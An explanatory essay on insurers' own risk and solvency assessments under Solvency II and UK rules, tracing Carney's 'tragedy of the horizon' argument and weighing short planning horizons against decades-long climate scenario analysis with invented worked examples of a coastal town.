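# The tragedy of the horizon: planning periods and long-term threats in companies' own risk assessments

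## What Carney meant, and how insurers assess their own risks

Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, called climate change the "tragedy of the horizon" in a 2015 speech to insurers. The phrase describes a threat whose worst effects fall beyond the period that decision-makers consider, so those able to act have little reason to. Others have since applied it to the way companies assess their own risks. EU law requires each insurer to carry out an Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA), which examines its risks and the capital it needs to bear them. Insurers commonly plan three to five years ahead, and many of their assessments extend no further, while climate damage builds over decades.

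Companies that develop advanced AI also assess their own risks, but for them the mismatch may be reversed, with harm arriving before a planning cycle ends. In both cases the damage depends on how long protection takes to put in place, which Carney's phrase does not cover.

### The speech at Lloyd's

Carney spoke at Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, on 29 September 2015, ten weeks before governments met in Paris to negotiate a climate agreement. He also chaired the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. G20 finance ministers had asked the Board that year to consider how the financial sector could take account of climate risk. In the speech, *Breaking the Tragedy of the Horizon*, Carney (2015) went through the evidence of warming and then asked why the world was not doing more about it.

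Environmental economists usually explained problems of this sort as a tragedy of the commons, in which each user of a shared resource gets all the gain from using it but bears only part of the damage. Carney said the solution to that tragedy lies in property rights and supply management. He described climate change instead as a problem of time. In his account, its catastrophic effects would come "beyond the traditional horizons of most actors", imposing a cost on future generations that the present generation has "no direct incentive to fix".

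The horizons he had in mind were the business cycle, the political cycle, and the horizon of central banks and similar authorities, which are bound by their mandates. The horizon for monetary policy is two to three years (two years in the Bank for International Settlements' copy of the speech). For financial stability policy it is somewhat longer, about a decade, which is the outer edge of the credit cycle. He added in a footnote that even credit ratings typically cover only the next three to five years.

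Carney argued that action on climate change cannot wait, because the risk depends on cumulative emissions. A limit of two degrees of warming implies a carbon budget, the total quantity that the world can still emit. Each year of inaction uses up part of that budget and makes the remaining adjustment steeper and more expensive. By the time climate change becomes a defining issue for financial stability, within that horizon of a decade or so, it may already be too late. Short planning horizons would do little harm if people could fix the problem quickly once it came into view.

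Carney described three channels through which climate change reaches the financial system. Physical risk is loss from climate and weather, such as floods and storms that damage property or disrupt trade. Transition risk is loss from the shift to a low-carbon economy, when new policies or technologies lead investors to revalue assets. Liability risk is the risk that people who have suffered climate damage may sue those they hold responsible, perhaps decades later, and that the defendants' insurers may have to pay. A BIS paper on insurers' climate risks lists the same three. The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), the EU body that coordinates national insurance supervisors, uses two categories, physical and transition risk, in its *Public statement on the monitoring exercise on the use of climate change* (2025). Its *Opinion on climate change risk scenarios in ORSA*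 (2021) includes legal claims among the possible consequences of the transition.

Insurers face these risks on both sides of the balance sheet, because they pay claims when storms hit and own assets that the transition to a low-carbon economy could devalue. UK insurers managed almost £2 trillion of assets in 2015, against liabilities that often ran for decades. Carney used an estimate that the carbon budget for limiting warming to two degrees amounted to between a fifth and a third of the world's proven reserves of oil, gas and coal, so most of those reserves might be worthless without expensive carbon capture. He also warned that an insurer's underwriters may prudently reprice or withdraw cover, and so lower the value of property that its own asset managers hold.

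Carney did not name insurers' planning period anywhere in the speech. He used the term "business cycle", which ordinarily means the economy's swing between boom and recession and not the length of a firm's business plan, although the footnote he attached to it concerned how few business leaders saw climate change as a pressing near-term risk. The figure of three to five years applies to credit ratings. He was rather complimentary about insurers and placed them among those with the greatest incentives to tackle climate change in the short term. Lloyd's already required its underwriters to consider climate change explicitly in their business plans, and UK insurers had stayed solvent through 2011, one of the worst years on record for insured losses. But he warned them about longer-term risks. Some estimates suggested that insurers' models could understate losses by as much as 50% if recent weather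 proved to be the new normal, and he told his audience not to assume from their ability to manage today's risks that the future was secure.

Others later applied Carney's argument to planning periods. By December 2016 the trade publication Carrier Management (2016) was explaining his paradox to insurance directors as one of "short business planning cycles". GlobalCapital's *Insurers found guilty of ‘tragedy of the horizon’ on climate change* applied the phrase to insurers themselves, in a report on an EIOPA consultation paper that criticised their heavy reliance on historical data. This extension of Carney's argument is reasonable, but his authority does not settle whether it is right.

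### His remedies, and the danger of a sudden correction

Carney proposed to bring distant costs into present prices, mainly through disclosure. He suggested that an industry-led task force design a voluntary standard for how companies that produce or emit carbon report their emissions and their plans for the move to net zero. Nearly 400 disclosure schemes already existed, and their number and inconsistency were part of the problem.

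The reasoning is that the price of a long-lived asset already depends on income far in the future. In a speech a year later, *Resolving the climate paradox*, Carney (2016) said that at the low interest rates of the time, payments more than five years away made up around 90% of the value of an average German utility bond. If investors know how exposed such a company is, they can mark down its bonds now, so a cost that is decades away affects managers who are still in their jobs.

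Carney proposed two additions to disclosure. Governments could publish a carbon price corridor, an indicative minimum and maximum price for carbon that would rise over time until the price fully offset the damage from emissions. Even a low starting price would let a company estimate its exposure. Firms could also run stress tests to estimate how severe but plausible climate scenarios would affect the returns of different businesses. He rejected changing banks' and insurers' capital rules to speed up green finance, arguing that history shows the danger of using such rules for anything other than financial stability. None of his proposals would require an insurer to assess itself over a longer period, though stress tests, which he likened to a time machine, come close.

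Carney also warned against a sudden correction. If investors abruptly reassessed the prospects of carbon-intensive companies, they could destabilise markets and set off losses that feed on one another, so he called an "abrupt resolution" of the tragedy a financial stability risk in itself. His 2016 speech described two paradoxes. "The future will be past" meant that action comes too late because the harm is distant, and "success is failure" meant that moving to a low-carbon economy too quickly could itself damage financial stability. As a small-scale example, he cited US coal, whose four largest producers had lost over 99% of their combined market value since the end of 2010. Three of them had recently filed for bankruptcy. Carney concluded that the transition should begin early and follow a predictable path. This also matters for longer risk assessments, because the correction would be abrupt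 if everyone in a market discovered the same distant risk in the same year.

### The one-year capital requirement and the ORSA

Since 2016 EU insurers have worked under a directive called Solvency II. It gives them two calculations with very different reach in time.

The Solvency Capital Requirement is the capital an insurer must hold against unexpected losses. EIOPA's *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement* reproduces Article 101, which defines it as the Value-at-Risk of the insurer's basic own funds at a confidence level of 99.5% over one year. Own funds are, broadly, assets minus liabilities. If X is the fall in own funds over the next twelve months, the requirement is the smallest amount c for which P(X ≤ c) ≥ 0.995, so a loss larger than c should occur in no more than one year in two hundred. The calculation covers existing business and the new business expected over the next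 twelve months, and includes only quantifiable risks. The risk of a flood thirty years from now affects the requirement only if it changes the value of assets or liabilities within those twelve months.

The one-year standard also offers less protection over long periods than it seems to. If every year is independent and equally risky, and an insurer restores its capital to exactly the requirement each January, the chance that its losses will exceed that capital in at least one year over three decades is 1 − 0.995³⁰, or about 14%. Climate change undermines the assumption that every year is equally risky as well.

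The ORSA is broader. Article 45, as reproduced in EIOPA's *Own risk and solvency assessment*, requires an insurer to work out its overall solvency needs given its own risks, risk tolerance and strategy, and to check that it continuously meets the capital requirements and the rules on provisions for claims. It must also judge how far its actual risks depart from the assumptions behind the one-year requirement. It must be able to identify the risks it faces "in the short and long term", and it must use the results of the assessment in its strategic decisions and report them to its supervisor. The article also rules out using the ORSA to calculate a capital requirement, so finding a serious threat in year 25 does not by itself oblige an insurer to hold more capital today.

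The law does not fix how many years ahead an insurer must look. Article 262 of the regulation that supplements the directive, set out in EIOPA's *Overall solvency needs*, refers only to the time periods "relevant" to the risks that the insurer faces in the long term. The closest thing to a minimum is in the explanatory text to EIOPA's *Guidelines on own risk and solvency assessment* (2015), under which an insurer needs to project its capital needs at least over its business planning period (the time its business plan covers) and take medium- and long-term risks into account "as appropriate". An insurer may look further ahead, but the planning period is the only definite length of time given, which may help to explain why many assessments stop there.

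Under the guidelines, an insurer should perform the ORSA at least annually, justify that frequency, and state in advance what would trigger an extra assessment. The directive also requires a new one without delay after any significant change in the firm's risks. The assessment should cover every material risk, including strategic and reputational risks that the one-year requirement leaves out. The board should take an active part in the assessment and challenge the results.

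Where appropriate, the insurer should also run stress tests or scenario analyses on its material risks. When the industry objected that EU law did not prescribe such testing, EIOPA answered that firms cannot plan for possible developments unless they analyse possible scenarios. Scenario analysis means working out the consequences of a specified possible future, without claiming that it will happen. An insurer might assume three degrees of warming by a given date and trace the effect on its claims and its bonds. A report by the Institute of International Finance, an industry association, distinguishes this from stress testing. Stress tests suit shorter horizons and specific shocks, such as a sudden policy change, while climate scenario analysis covers a range of pathways over a longer period, usually varies more parameters at once and may be qualitative. By that usage, much of what Carney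 called stress testing is scenario analysis.

Supervisors have used the ORSA's flexibility to press insurers to take a longer view of climate risk. EIOPA (2020) cited its earlier recommendation that insurers consider climate risk beyond the one-year horizon, and its 2021 opinion covered longer periods. A recital to the 2025 directive amending Solvency II records the European Commission's commitment to propose that insurers carry out climate scenario analysis.

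In April EIOPA (2026) opened a consultation on shortening 13 sets of its Solvency II guidelines, including those on the ORSA, to reduce administrative burdens. According to *EIOPA Consultation on the Shortening of Solvency II Guidelines*, a summary for Europe's actuarial associations (Hadjistyllis, 2026), the proposal would delete around 83 of 294 guidelines, and the revised versions take effect on 30 January 2027. EIOPA argues that the deleted text is redundant or that firms already follow it routinely. The actuaries replied that firms may behave consistently because the guidelines exist.

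### When a warning comes too late

Whether an assessment covers a long enough period depends on three quantities. The assessment horizon, H, is how far ahead it covers. The review interval, R, is the time between assessments. The lead time, L, is the time from deciding on a protective measure to having it in working order. For an insurer that does the minimum, R is one year and H is the planning period. L varies widely between measures: an insurer can change a premium at the next renewal, but a flood barrier may take decades to plan, finance and build.

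Suppose a harm will arrive at time T, beyond the range of today's assessment. It comes within range at T − H, but the firm sees it only at the next assessment, which may be up to R later. The firm therefore first sees the threat between T − H and T − H + R. If it decides at once, protection is ready L later, between T − H + L and T − H + R + L. Subtracting T gives the delay, which lies between L − H and L + R − H. A negative delay means that protection is ready before the harm arrives.

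Protection is certain to be ready in time only if the larger of those two figures is zero or less, which gives the condition

H ≥ L + R.

Protection can come too late if H is shorter than L + R, and it will come too late if H is shorter than L, no matter when the assessments take place.

In an invented example, a harm arrives in year 30, protection takes 20 years to build, and the firm assesses its risks every year over a five-year horizon. The firm first sees the threat in year 25, or in year 26 if the previous assessment just missed it. Protection is ready in year 45 or 46, 15 to 16 years late. This is a distant-risk mismatch, in which the threat lies beyond the assessment horizon and preparing for it takes longer than the warning the horizon gives. In the table, one number changes at a time and the harm always arrives in year 30.

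| Horizon H | Review interval R | Lead time L | Threat first seen | Protection ready | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1 year | 20 years | year 25–26 | year 45–46 | 15–16 years late |
| 5 years | 3 months | 20 years | year 25–25¼ | year 45–45¼ | 15–15¼ years late |
| 20 years | 1 year | 20 years | year 10–11 | year 30–31 | up to 1 year late |
| 21 years | 1 year | 20 years | year 9–10 | year 29–30 | in time |
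| 5 years | 1 year | 1 year | year 25–26 | year 26–27 | 3–4 years early |

More frequent assessment hardly helps with a slow and distant threat, because the delay depends almost entirely on H and L. Going from annual to quarterly reviews shortens a delay of 15 years or more by at most nine months, and the directive's rule about reassessing after a significant change shortens it by at most a year.

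The condition optimistically assumes that the first assessment to cover the date recognises the threat, that managers act on it the same day and that the work finishes on schedule. Any hesitation adds to L. But it also assumes that the assessment is the firm's only source of warning, which is too pessimistic, because people at insurers can learn that the climate is changing without an ORSA.

An insurer might choose the last row of the table to describe itself. Warren Buffett, whose company Berkshire Hathaway owns large insurance businesses, wrote in a passage Carney quoted in 2016 that insurers customarily write one-year policies and reprice them annually, so a higher risk of loss soon leads to a higher premium. With a lead time of about a year, a five-year horizon is ample. Carney replied that insurers who keep adjusting this way may eventually leave growing parts of the economy uninsurable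 without public support. Measures that would prevent this, such as flood defences and lower emissions, have long lead times and are mostly outside an insurer's control. How much a longer horizon would help an insurer therefore depends a good deal on which measures it controls.

Managers also need a motive to act, which the condition does not cover. With a horizon of 50 years, the firm in the example would see the threat in today's assessment and could have protection ready in year 20, ten years early. Its managers could still decide to do nothing, because the loss would fall on their successors and the ORSA would not by itself require them to hold more capital in the meantime.

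## The case for assessing risks decades ahead

Supervisors who want longer assessments point out that an insurer's decisions often bind it for much longer than its business plan covers. A contract or bond already on its books may cause a loss after its current managers have left.

### Commitments that outlast the business plan

The case for looking decades ahead is clearest when a company makes promises that last that long. A life insurer that sells an annuity owes the customer an income until death, and British courts can order an insurer to pay an injured person regular sums for life. To meet these promises, insurers hold bonds, loans and property for similarly long periods. The Prudential Regulation Authority is the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers. Its *Supervisory statement 5/25* (2025) asks insurers with such liabilities to consider losses over a longer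 period than insurers whose claims settle quickly. Where climate risk is material, they should also allow for an asset losing value at any time while they plan to hold it.

On this reasoning, a firm's balance sheet should determine how far ahead it assesses risks. An insurer that plans to hold a bond for 25 years depends on the borrower's financial health for that whole period, but a five-year assessment leaves out the last 20 years.

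The argument is harder to make for a home or motor insurer of the kind Buffett described, which reprices its policies every year and has few long commitments. But such an insurer could still lose its business. According to EIOPA's *Opinion on the supervision of the use of climate change risk scenarios* (2021), more extreme weather may raise demand for insurance but also make it so expensive that the market shrinks, and some places may become uninsurable. Reinsurers, which insure insurers, may also withdraw. Insurance already covered only 35% of Europe's losses from extreme weather. The move to a low-carbon economy can also take customers away, for example from a marine insurer whose clients ship oil and gas. A firm needs years to build a new line of business, so it gains little from learning in year 24 that its main market will be gone by year 28.

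Delay also makes adjustment more expensive. The Prudential Regulation Authority argues that the longer the economy puts off cutting emissions, the more disruptive the transition is likely to be. Carney makes a similar point about the carbon budget. No single insurer controls how fast emissions fall, but each can adjust its own investments more easily if it starts early. With twenty years' notice, it can let its coal bonds mature and buy something else. If it learns of the risk at the same time as everyone else, it has to sell into a falling market. The regulator tells insurers to be cautious about assuming they will find reinsurance or willing buyers in such conditions, because other firms may be looking for them too.

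An insurer can assess climate risks decades ahead without being able to predict the climate or the economy of 2055. The Prudential Regulation Authority considers these risks foreseeable to some extent, although it accepts that their scale and timing are uncertain. Physical risk grows if emissions continue on roughly their present path, and transition risk probably grows if they fall. An insurer cannot know which mixture of the two it will face, but it has little reason to plan for a future with neither.

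This is a good argument, but supervisors had not measured the benefits when they first made it. EIOPA was confident that the benefits would most likely outweigh the costs to insurers, though it admitted that it had not directly estimated the cost of developing the necessary tools. It also expected insurers that considered long-term risks to do less harm to the climate, which depends on those insurers changing what they insure and invest in.

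### From one year to eighty

The European Commission asked EIOPA in August 2018 how Solvency II should deal with sustainability, and climate change in particular. In slides on its draft answer, EIOPA compared the capital requirement, which covers losses over one year, with global warming, which at the current rate was likely to reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052.

EIOPA chose to address longer-term risks outside the capital requirement rather than propose a longer period for the requirement itself. AMICE (2019), the European association of mutual and cooperative insurers, agreed that the capital horizon should stay as it was and thought scenario analysis and stress testing better suited to climate change. EIOPA's final advice that September, the *Opinion on sustainability within Solvency II* (2019), recommended that insurers consider climate risks beyond one year through their governance,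 risk management and ORSA.

This settled where the longer view belonged. EIOPA (2020) then addressed how far ahead it should reach in a second opinion, which it put out for consultation in October 2020 and published in final form the following April. In it, EIOPA says national supervisors should expect insurers to assess long-term climate risk using scenario analysis, over a period that could be longer than the usual ORSA horizon and might appropriately run to decades.

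In EIOPA's examples for climate, "short-term" means the next 5 to 10 years, "mid-term" the next 30 and "long-term" the next 80, to about the end of the century. An insurer's usual horizon of three to five years is therefore no longer than the lower end of the short-term range. A date described as "long-term" in an ordinary ORSA can be practically the present to a climate scientist. However, EIOPA's ranges are illustrations, and an insurer that looked only 25 years ahead would not have broken a rule.

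An insurer for which climate risk is material should examine at least two long-term scenarios, one in which warming stays below 2°C, preferably at no more than 1.5°C, and one in which it exceeds 2°C. Using both makes it harder for a firm to plan only for the future that suits it best, since the cooler scenario generally involves more transition risk and the hotter one more physical risk. EIOPA allowed other temperature combinations if they suited a firm's exposures better, as long as the scenarios covered a wide enough range of both kinds of risk. An insurer that judges climate risk immaterial need not run the scenarios but must explain how it reached that judgement.

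None of this bound insurers in the way a directive does. The consultant and lobbyist Lowet (2022), in *Preserving the full meaning of the O in the ORSA*, pointed out that EU law did not yet require insurers to run long-term climate scenarios, and that the Commission had proposed such a duty only in September 2021. EIOPA said it was only clarifying existing law, because Solvency II already required insurers to assess all their material risks, short-term and long-term. Both points are fair, since the general duty existed but the two scenarios and the horizon of decades were EIOPA's interpretation of it.

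### A coastal town over five years and over thirty

One of EIOPA's examples is a place that faces no flood risk now but will face it later because the sea is rising. An invented town shows how much depends on the horizon. A wall protects it from the sea, and at today's sea level a storm overtops the wall once in 500 years on average. Suppose that every 10 centimetres of sea-level rise doubles the frequency of such floods. Once the sea has risen by s centimetres, the average number of years between floods is

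500 ÷ 2^(s/10).

The table applies this formula to two steady rates of rise, a slower one for a world that limits warming and a faster one for a world that does not.

| Sea-level rise | Today | Year 5 | Year 30 | Year 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm a year | 500 years | 420 years | 177 years | 31 years |
| 10 mm a year | 500 years | 354 years | 63 years | 2 years |

If a flood does €100,000 of damage to a typical house, the expected loss per house is €200 a year today. In year 5 it will be €238 on the slower path and €283 on the faster one. An insurer that reprices its policies annually can absorb an increase of that size without changing anything else. By year 30 the expected loss will be €566 on the slower path and €1,600 on the faster one. A five-year assessment would gain little from modelling both paths, since they are only €45 apart in year 5, but by year 30 the gap is more than €1,000.

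Now suppose the insurer also makes 30-year mortgage loans in the town. The chance that a given house floods at least once during the loan is about 6% if today's odds hold, 10% on the slower path and 18% on the faster one. The insurer can raise the premium on the house next year, but it has already made the loan.

Finally, suppose that reinsurers withdraw from the town once floods come more often than once in 100 years, and that the houses lose much of their value without cover. On the faster path, this happens shortly after year 23. An insurer that looks five years ahead every year first sees this coming in year 19. By then it has kept lending for 18 years, and its most recent loans run until year 48. A higher wall takes 20 years to plan and build, so even if the town starts at once, the wall will be finished in year 39, about 16 years too late.

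With a 30-year horizon, today's assessment includes the same date. The insurer can immediately stop making long loans in the lowest streets, and the town could have its wall in year 20. On the slower path, the reinsurers do not leave until year 46, which is beyond that horizon. But a 30-year assessment repeated annually would first include that date in year 17, and a wall begun then would be ready nine years before they leave.

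The insurer depends on the town for the wall, but it can change its own lending policy in a week. It needs to look far ahead when setting that policy because its loans stay on its books for decades.

### Less precision and fewer updates

EIOPA told supervisors to expect balance-sheet projections in long-term climate scenarios to be less precise and less frequent than short-term assessments. It did not ask insurers to project their solvency to 2050 or 2100 in the usual detail, and those without experience could begin with a largely qualitative analysis.

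The two exercises can differ in precision because they serve different purposes. A solvency calculation produces the amount of capital an insurer needs, which is compared with the amount it has. A small error can change whether the insurer meets the requirement, with legal consequences. A long-term scenario tests whether the insurer's strategy would survive hypothetical conditions. In the coastal town, the insurer would face the same choice about mortgages whether floods in year 30 were expected once every 63 years or once every 80, because either frequency is high enough for reinsurers to leave.

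Greater precision would also be largely illusory. An insurer's balance sheet in thirty years will consist mostly of policies it has not yet sold. EIOPA noted that projections of this length must include such future business and that uncertainty grows with the horizon. It therefore allowed simpler methods that focus on the main drivers of risk.

This tolerance has limits. The difference between 63 and 80 years does not change the mortgage decision, but the difference between the two scenarios, 63 and 177 years, may well change it. If the analysis shows that a strategy fails in one scenario, the board must still decide how much to spend to avoid that failure.

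EIOPA reasoned that events in a single year do little to change a scenario that runs for decades, so insurers could update long-term scenarios less than once a year if they showed they had acquired no new material exposures. They could also update part of the analysis when better data or methods appeared.

Under the condition H ≥ L + R, a firm gives up little by assessing risks less often over a longer horizon. An annual assessment with a five-year horizon guarantees timely warning only for measures with a lead time of four years or less. An assessment every three years with a thirty-year horizon raises that limit to 27 years. The firm gains 25 years of warning from the longer horizon and loses two to the longer review interval.

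That calculation holds for slow threats such as sea-level rise, but other climate risks can arrive quickly. A government can introduce a carbon tax within a year, and investors can mark down coal companies in an afternoon. EIOPA therefore kept the short-term assessment of climate risk and added a long-term one. An insurer that ran only the thirty-year exercise, every third year, would be badly prepared for a new carbon tax, even if it had prepared well for flooding.

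### What the current rules set

The UK regulator's statement took effect on 3 December 2025 and replaced one from 2019. Firms had until 3 June 2026 to review how far they met the new expectations and plan for any gaps. The EU rules are in *Directive (EU) 2025/2* (2025), which inserts Article 45a, on climate scenarios, into Solvency II. Member states must pass national laws by 29 January 2027 and apply them from the following day, so the article does not yet apply to any insurer.

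| | EIOPA, 2021 opinion | Prudential Regulation Authority, current statement | European Union, Article 45a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Decades, with 5–10, 30 and 80 years as examples | No fixed number of years; depends on the firm's exposures and the use of the analysis | "Long-term", with no number of years |
| Scenarios | At least two, below and above 2°C | A range that the firm chooses and justifies | At least two, below and significantly above 2°C |
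| Updating of long-term analysis | Less than annually, if justified | Annual check on whether it still serves its purpose | Impact analysis and review of scenarios at least every three years |
| Date | April 2021 | 3 December 2025 | 30 January 2027 |

The Prudential Regulation Authority says that a firm choosing its horizon should consider, among other factors, how long it expects to hold its investments, how long its insurance liabilities will take to run off, and how long it would need to adapt its business model. The last factor gives a firm that needs 15 years to leave a market a reason to look at least 15 years ahead, even if its planning period is shorter.

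The horizon also depends on the purpose of the analysis. For business strategy, the Prudential Regulation Authority suggests a medium to long horizon, long enough to capture distant developments "that may require action now". Firms should check at least once a year whether their latest long-term analysis still serves its purpose, and consider redoing it if circumstances change suddenly, but they need not produce a full new analysis every year. For risk management the horizon is typically short, and for setting capital it follows the ORSA. As in EIOPA's opinion, scenarios for distant risks should rely more on narrative and expert judgement than on elaborate models.

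The UK regulator also tries to link identifying a threat to acting on it. If an insurer counts on future actions to protect itself, it should identify which ones it needs to take early as a precaution. For the rest, its ORSA should describe what would trigger them, such as a point at which it would reduce its flood cover. If it decides to accept a material risk, the ORSA should explain why. None of this compels an insurer to act early, but a board that has written down a trigger will find it harder to ignore when it is reached.

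The one-year capital requirement can also reflect some distant risks. The Prudential Regulation Authority points out that it must capture how an insurer's view of risks over the whole life of its liabilities could change within the year. If new evidence in March alters what an insurer expects to pay its annuity customers in the 2050s, the value of those liabilities changes in March. For natural catastrophes, by contrast, the EU directive requires EIOPA to review the standard parameters for this part of the capital requirement at least every five years in the light of climate science. The requirement will still cover one year at a time, but the reviews should keep its estimate of a bad year up to date as the climate changes.

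Article 45a turns the main expectations of the 2021 opinion into law, with some changes. The hotter scenario must now involve warming "significantly higher" than 2°C, so a scenario of 2.1°C, which would have met EIOPA's wording, probably no longer suffices. Insurers may choose how often to analyse the effect of the scenarios on their business, in proportion to the risk, but must now do so at least every three years. They must review the scenarios at least as often, taking account of how well their earlier tools performed. The article is less specific than the opinion about the time horizon. It sets no bands or minimum, and the recital that explains it says only that climate risks can take longer to materialise than the period used for the capital requirement.

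The order of the steps in Article 45a creates a further difficulty. An insurer first judges whether it has material exposure to climate risk, and must run the long-term scenarios only if it does. The insurer in the coastal town could make that judgement over five years, find an increase of at most €83 a year in expected losses per house, and conclude in good faith that it has nothing to analyse. EIOPA anticipated this and said that insurers assessing their exposure to physical risk have to examine how climate change will affect it in future. It also warned them not to dismiss the risk because their current reinsurance covers it. The article requires the insurer to demonstrate its conclusion on materiality but sets no period for the test, so much will depend on whether national supervisors hold firms to EIOPA's reading.

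Small and non-complex insurers must also judge whether their exposure is material, but the European Union exempts them from the scenarios even if it is. The exemption saves them a real expense, but it could leave out a local insurer whose customers all live along one stretch of coast. The Prudential Regulation Authority notes that firms of any size may be significantly exposed, particularly if their business is geographically concentrated. It instead lets smaller firms use simpler tools, as long as they allow for the tools' limitations.

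## The case for keeping assessments within the planning period

Insurers' associations accepted that climate change would affect their members for decades, but they doubted that an individual insurer could put useful numbers on it. In its response to EIOPA's draft opinion, *Consultation on draft supervisory opinion on the use of climate change risk* (2021), AMICE agreed that both short-term and long-term climate risks were relevant to the ORSA but objected to long-range calculation. It said that most insurers look no more than ten years ahead because experience has taught them that any quantitative outlook beyond that is "pure speculation". It considered scenarios of up to five or ten years more useful and thought that firms could assess the longer term only qualitatively.

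A qualitative assessment is enough for some decisions. The insurer in the coastal town could stop lending in the lowest streets without knowing whether reinsurers will leave in year 23 or year 46. But to decide how much to lend in the rest of the town, or how much to contribute to a higher wall, its board needs at least a rough idea of the sums involved.

### Why insurers distrust distant numbers

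A long projection depends on decisions that other people have not yet made. AMICE gave the example of flooding, where the risk depends on how much the sea rises relative to any improvement in a town's defences. Suppose the coastal town raises its wall by 20 centimetres in year 15. On the faster path, the sea will have risen by 30 centimetres in year 30, and the higher wall offsets 20 of those. The expected loss per house in that year falls from €1,600 to €400. On the slower path with the old wall, it would be €566, so the town's decision affects the loss more than the difference between the two climate scenarios does.

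Published estimates of long-run damage have also been unstable. The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), an international group of central banks and supervisors, revised its long-term scenarios in November 2024. *NGFS scenarios and the damage done*, by Carbon Tracker, a think tank that studies climate risk in financial markets, reports that under the new estimates 2°C of warming would cost the world 15% of its GDP by 2050, and 3°C would cost it 30% by 2100. These were three times the earlier figures. A year later the NGFS (2025) warned users that the paper behind the estimates, by Kotz and colleagues, had drawn academic criticism after it appeared in *Nature*, and the journal retracted it that December. An insurer that used these figures in its ORSA would have had to triple its damage estimate and then consider reversing the change. The retraction did not affect scenario outputs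 that did not use the paper's loss estimates.

EIOPA told supervisors to expect less precise numbers over long periods. In its *Feedback statement* (2022) on the practical guidance that followed its opinion, EIOPA also accepted that insurers might struggle to find good data and said they should have a lot of freedom to choose their sources.

AMICE insisted that climate scenarios in the ORSA should not lead to higher capital requirements. A threefold error would be ruinous if the scenarios were used to set those requirements, but in a test of strategy it matters only if it changes the decision. If an insurer's property loans would do well when the economy lost 5% and badly when it lost 15%, its plans depend on how much the economy will lose, which nobody knows, so it has reason to be cautious about loans it cannot easily sell.

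AMICE also worried that speculative scenarios could give insurers a false feeling of control, and that a fixed requirement could make them focus too narrowly and miss other important risks. A false feeling of control is a real danger, but short assessments can create it too, since a board could find the five-year figures for the coastal town very reassuring.

Insurers also complained that boards could not act on the results. Several respondents to the consultation on EIOPA's guidance pointed to the mismatch between long-term quantitative scenarios and a business plan of three to five years. They feared that the scenarios would do little to guide management decisions and would not fit into firms' short-term action plans. AMICE went further and said that costs outweigh benefits when scenarios extend beyond the horizon of the business plan and the needs of key management decisions. EIOPA replied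 that climate change has a much longer horizon than the usual ORSA, and that reconciling the two might require a new approach.

This reply acknowledges the difficulty but gives a board no guidance on what to do with a scenario for 2055. A better answer is that a five-year plan can include decisions with much longer effects, such as the coastal insurer's 30-year loans. But a long scenario has almost no bearing on next year's premiums, so the insurers' complaint is fair for a firm whose plan consists mainly of such short-term decisions.

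A separate objection concerned who should choose the horizon. Insurance Europe, the federation of Europe's national insurance associations, welcomed the guidance in *Insurers raise concerns about aspects of EIOPA’s climate change ORSA guidance* (2022) but said it risked becoming a de facto standard. Supervisors could then ask an insurer to justify any departure from it, although the ORSA is supposed to be the company's own analysis. EIOPA agreed that diversity was important and encouraged insurers to choose the approach that best represented their business. But Insurance Europe had reason to be suspicious. EIOPA's 2021 opinion had already favoured a move towards "a degree of standardisation", and Article 45a has since put two temperature scenarios into law. The objection does not favour a short horizon as such, however, since an insurer free to choose could choose a long one.

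### Repricing every year

AMICE thought a short horizon was safe mainly because insurers can adjust. It described climate change as a gradual process to which they can respond by changing their premiums, reinsurance and investments. Non-life insurers, which cover property and vehicles among other things, already pick up changes in risk when they set premiums and reserves, because they draw on their most recent claims.

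This is plausible for a home insurer. On the faster path in the coastal town, the expected loss per house rises by about 7% a year. An insurer that estimates the risk correctly each January and charges accordingly is never more than a year behind, and it doesn't need a forecast for 2055 to set a premium for 2027. Recent claims also reflect changes that a climate model would miss, such as the steps business owners take to protect themselves after bad weather. AMICE gave the example of greenhouses fitted with tempered glass, which hail damages less easily.

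Estimating the risk correctly from past claims is harder. Suppose the town's insurer sets its premium in year 30 from the average risk over the previous 20 years. On the faster path, that average is about €836 per house, roughly half the true figure of €1,600, because floods were much less likely at the start of the period. Even that average assumes more information than the insurer has. It can only count floods, and there is about an 85% chance that the town had none in those 20 years.

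An insurer can do better by pooling claims from many towns, or by using a catastrophe model, which simulates storms and floods and the damage they would cause. AMICE said that insurers already model such perils to the best of their knowledge. But an insurer that uses a model relies on it to allow for a changing climate, and the claims record alone offers little reassurance. EIOPA had already warned that historical data could become irrelevant, GlobalCapital reported.

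AMICE said that insurers can adapt in good time, with one exception, a "global cascade of tipping points". A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system, such as an ice sheet, changes abruptly or in a way that is hard to reverse. In a cascade, one such change sets off others. This is a large exception, because an insurer cannot tell from recent claims how close any of these thresholds is.

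As further evidence of adaptability, AMICE pointed out that private insurers had survived changes in technology, military conflict and the breakdown of communism. It credited the strong incentive to succeed in a competitive market and saw no evidence that climate change would stop this incentive from working. But an industry can survive while some of its firms fail, and each insurer carries out the ORSA to assess whether it might fail itself.

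A life insurer has much less room to adjust, because once it has sold an annuity, it cannot charge the customer more for living longer than expected. AMICE noted that milder winters may partly offset the extra deaths from heatwaves, and that the combined effect depends on an insurer's exposure in different age groups. Milder winters could therefore raise costs for an insurer that mainly pays annuities, because its customers would live longer, and those costs would emerge over decades.

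An insurer can still change its investments. AMICE argued that markets are well aware of climate issues and that prices necessarily take them into account. If so, an insurer that holds a risky bond receives a fair return for the risk, but it cannot avoid a loss by selling after bad news, because the price falls as soon as the news arrives. AMICE itself said that prices adapt immediately to new expectations. It also said that a shift to low-carbon investments by all institutional investors could create systemic risk, a danger to the financial system as a whole.

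In its later work on capital requirements for transition risk, the European insurance supervisor EIOPA (2024) argued that older price data might not adequately capture the risk because they predate climate objectives such as those agreed in Paris in 2015, and that it was important to look forward as well as back. This is a good reason not to estimate future losses from past prices alone, but it does not show whether today's prices are right.

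### When an insurer stops offering cover

An insurer that cannot charge enough for flood risk can protect itself by declining to renew the policy, as long as it does so before a flood. It may not be able to raise premiums enough first, because customers may refuse to pay or a government may have to approve the increase. It also cannot count on reinsurance to cover the shortfall, since reinsurers may withdraw too.

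Leaving also costs an insurer money if it has other business in the place. The coastal town's insurer would reduce the value of its own mortgage loans there by withdrawing cover, which is the conflict between underwriters and asset managers that Carney described. An insurer with only one-year policies in the town would not face this conflict, though it would lose the customers.

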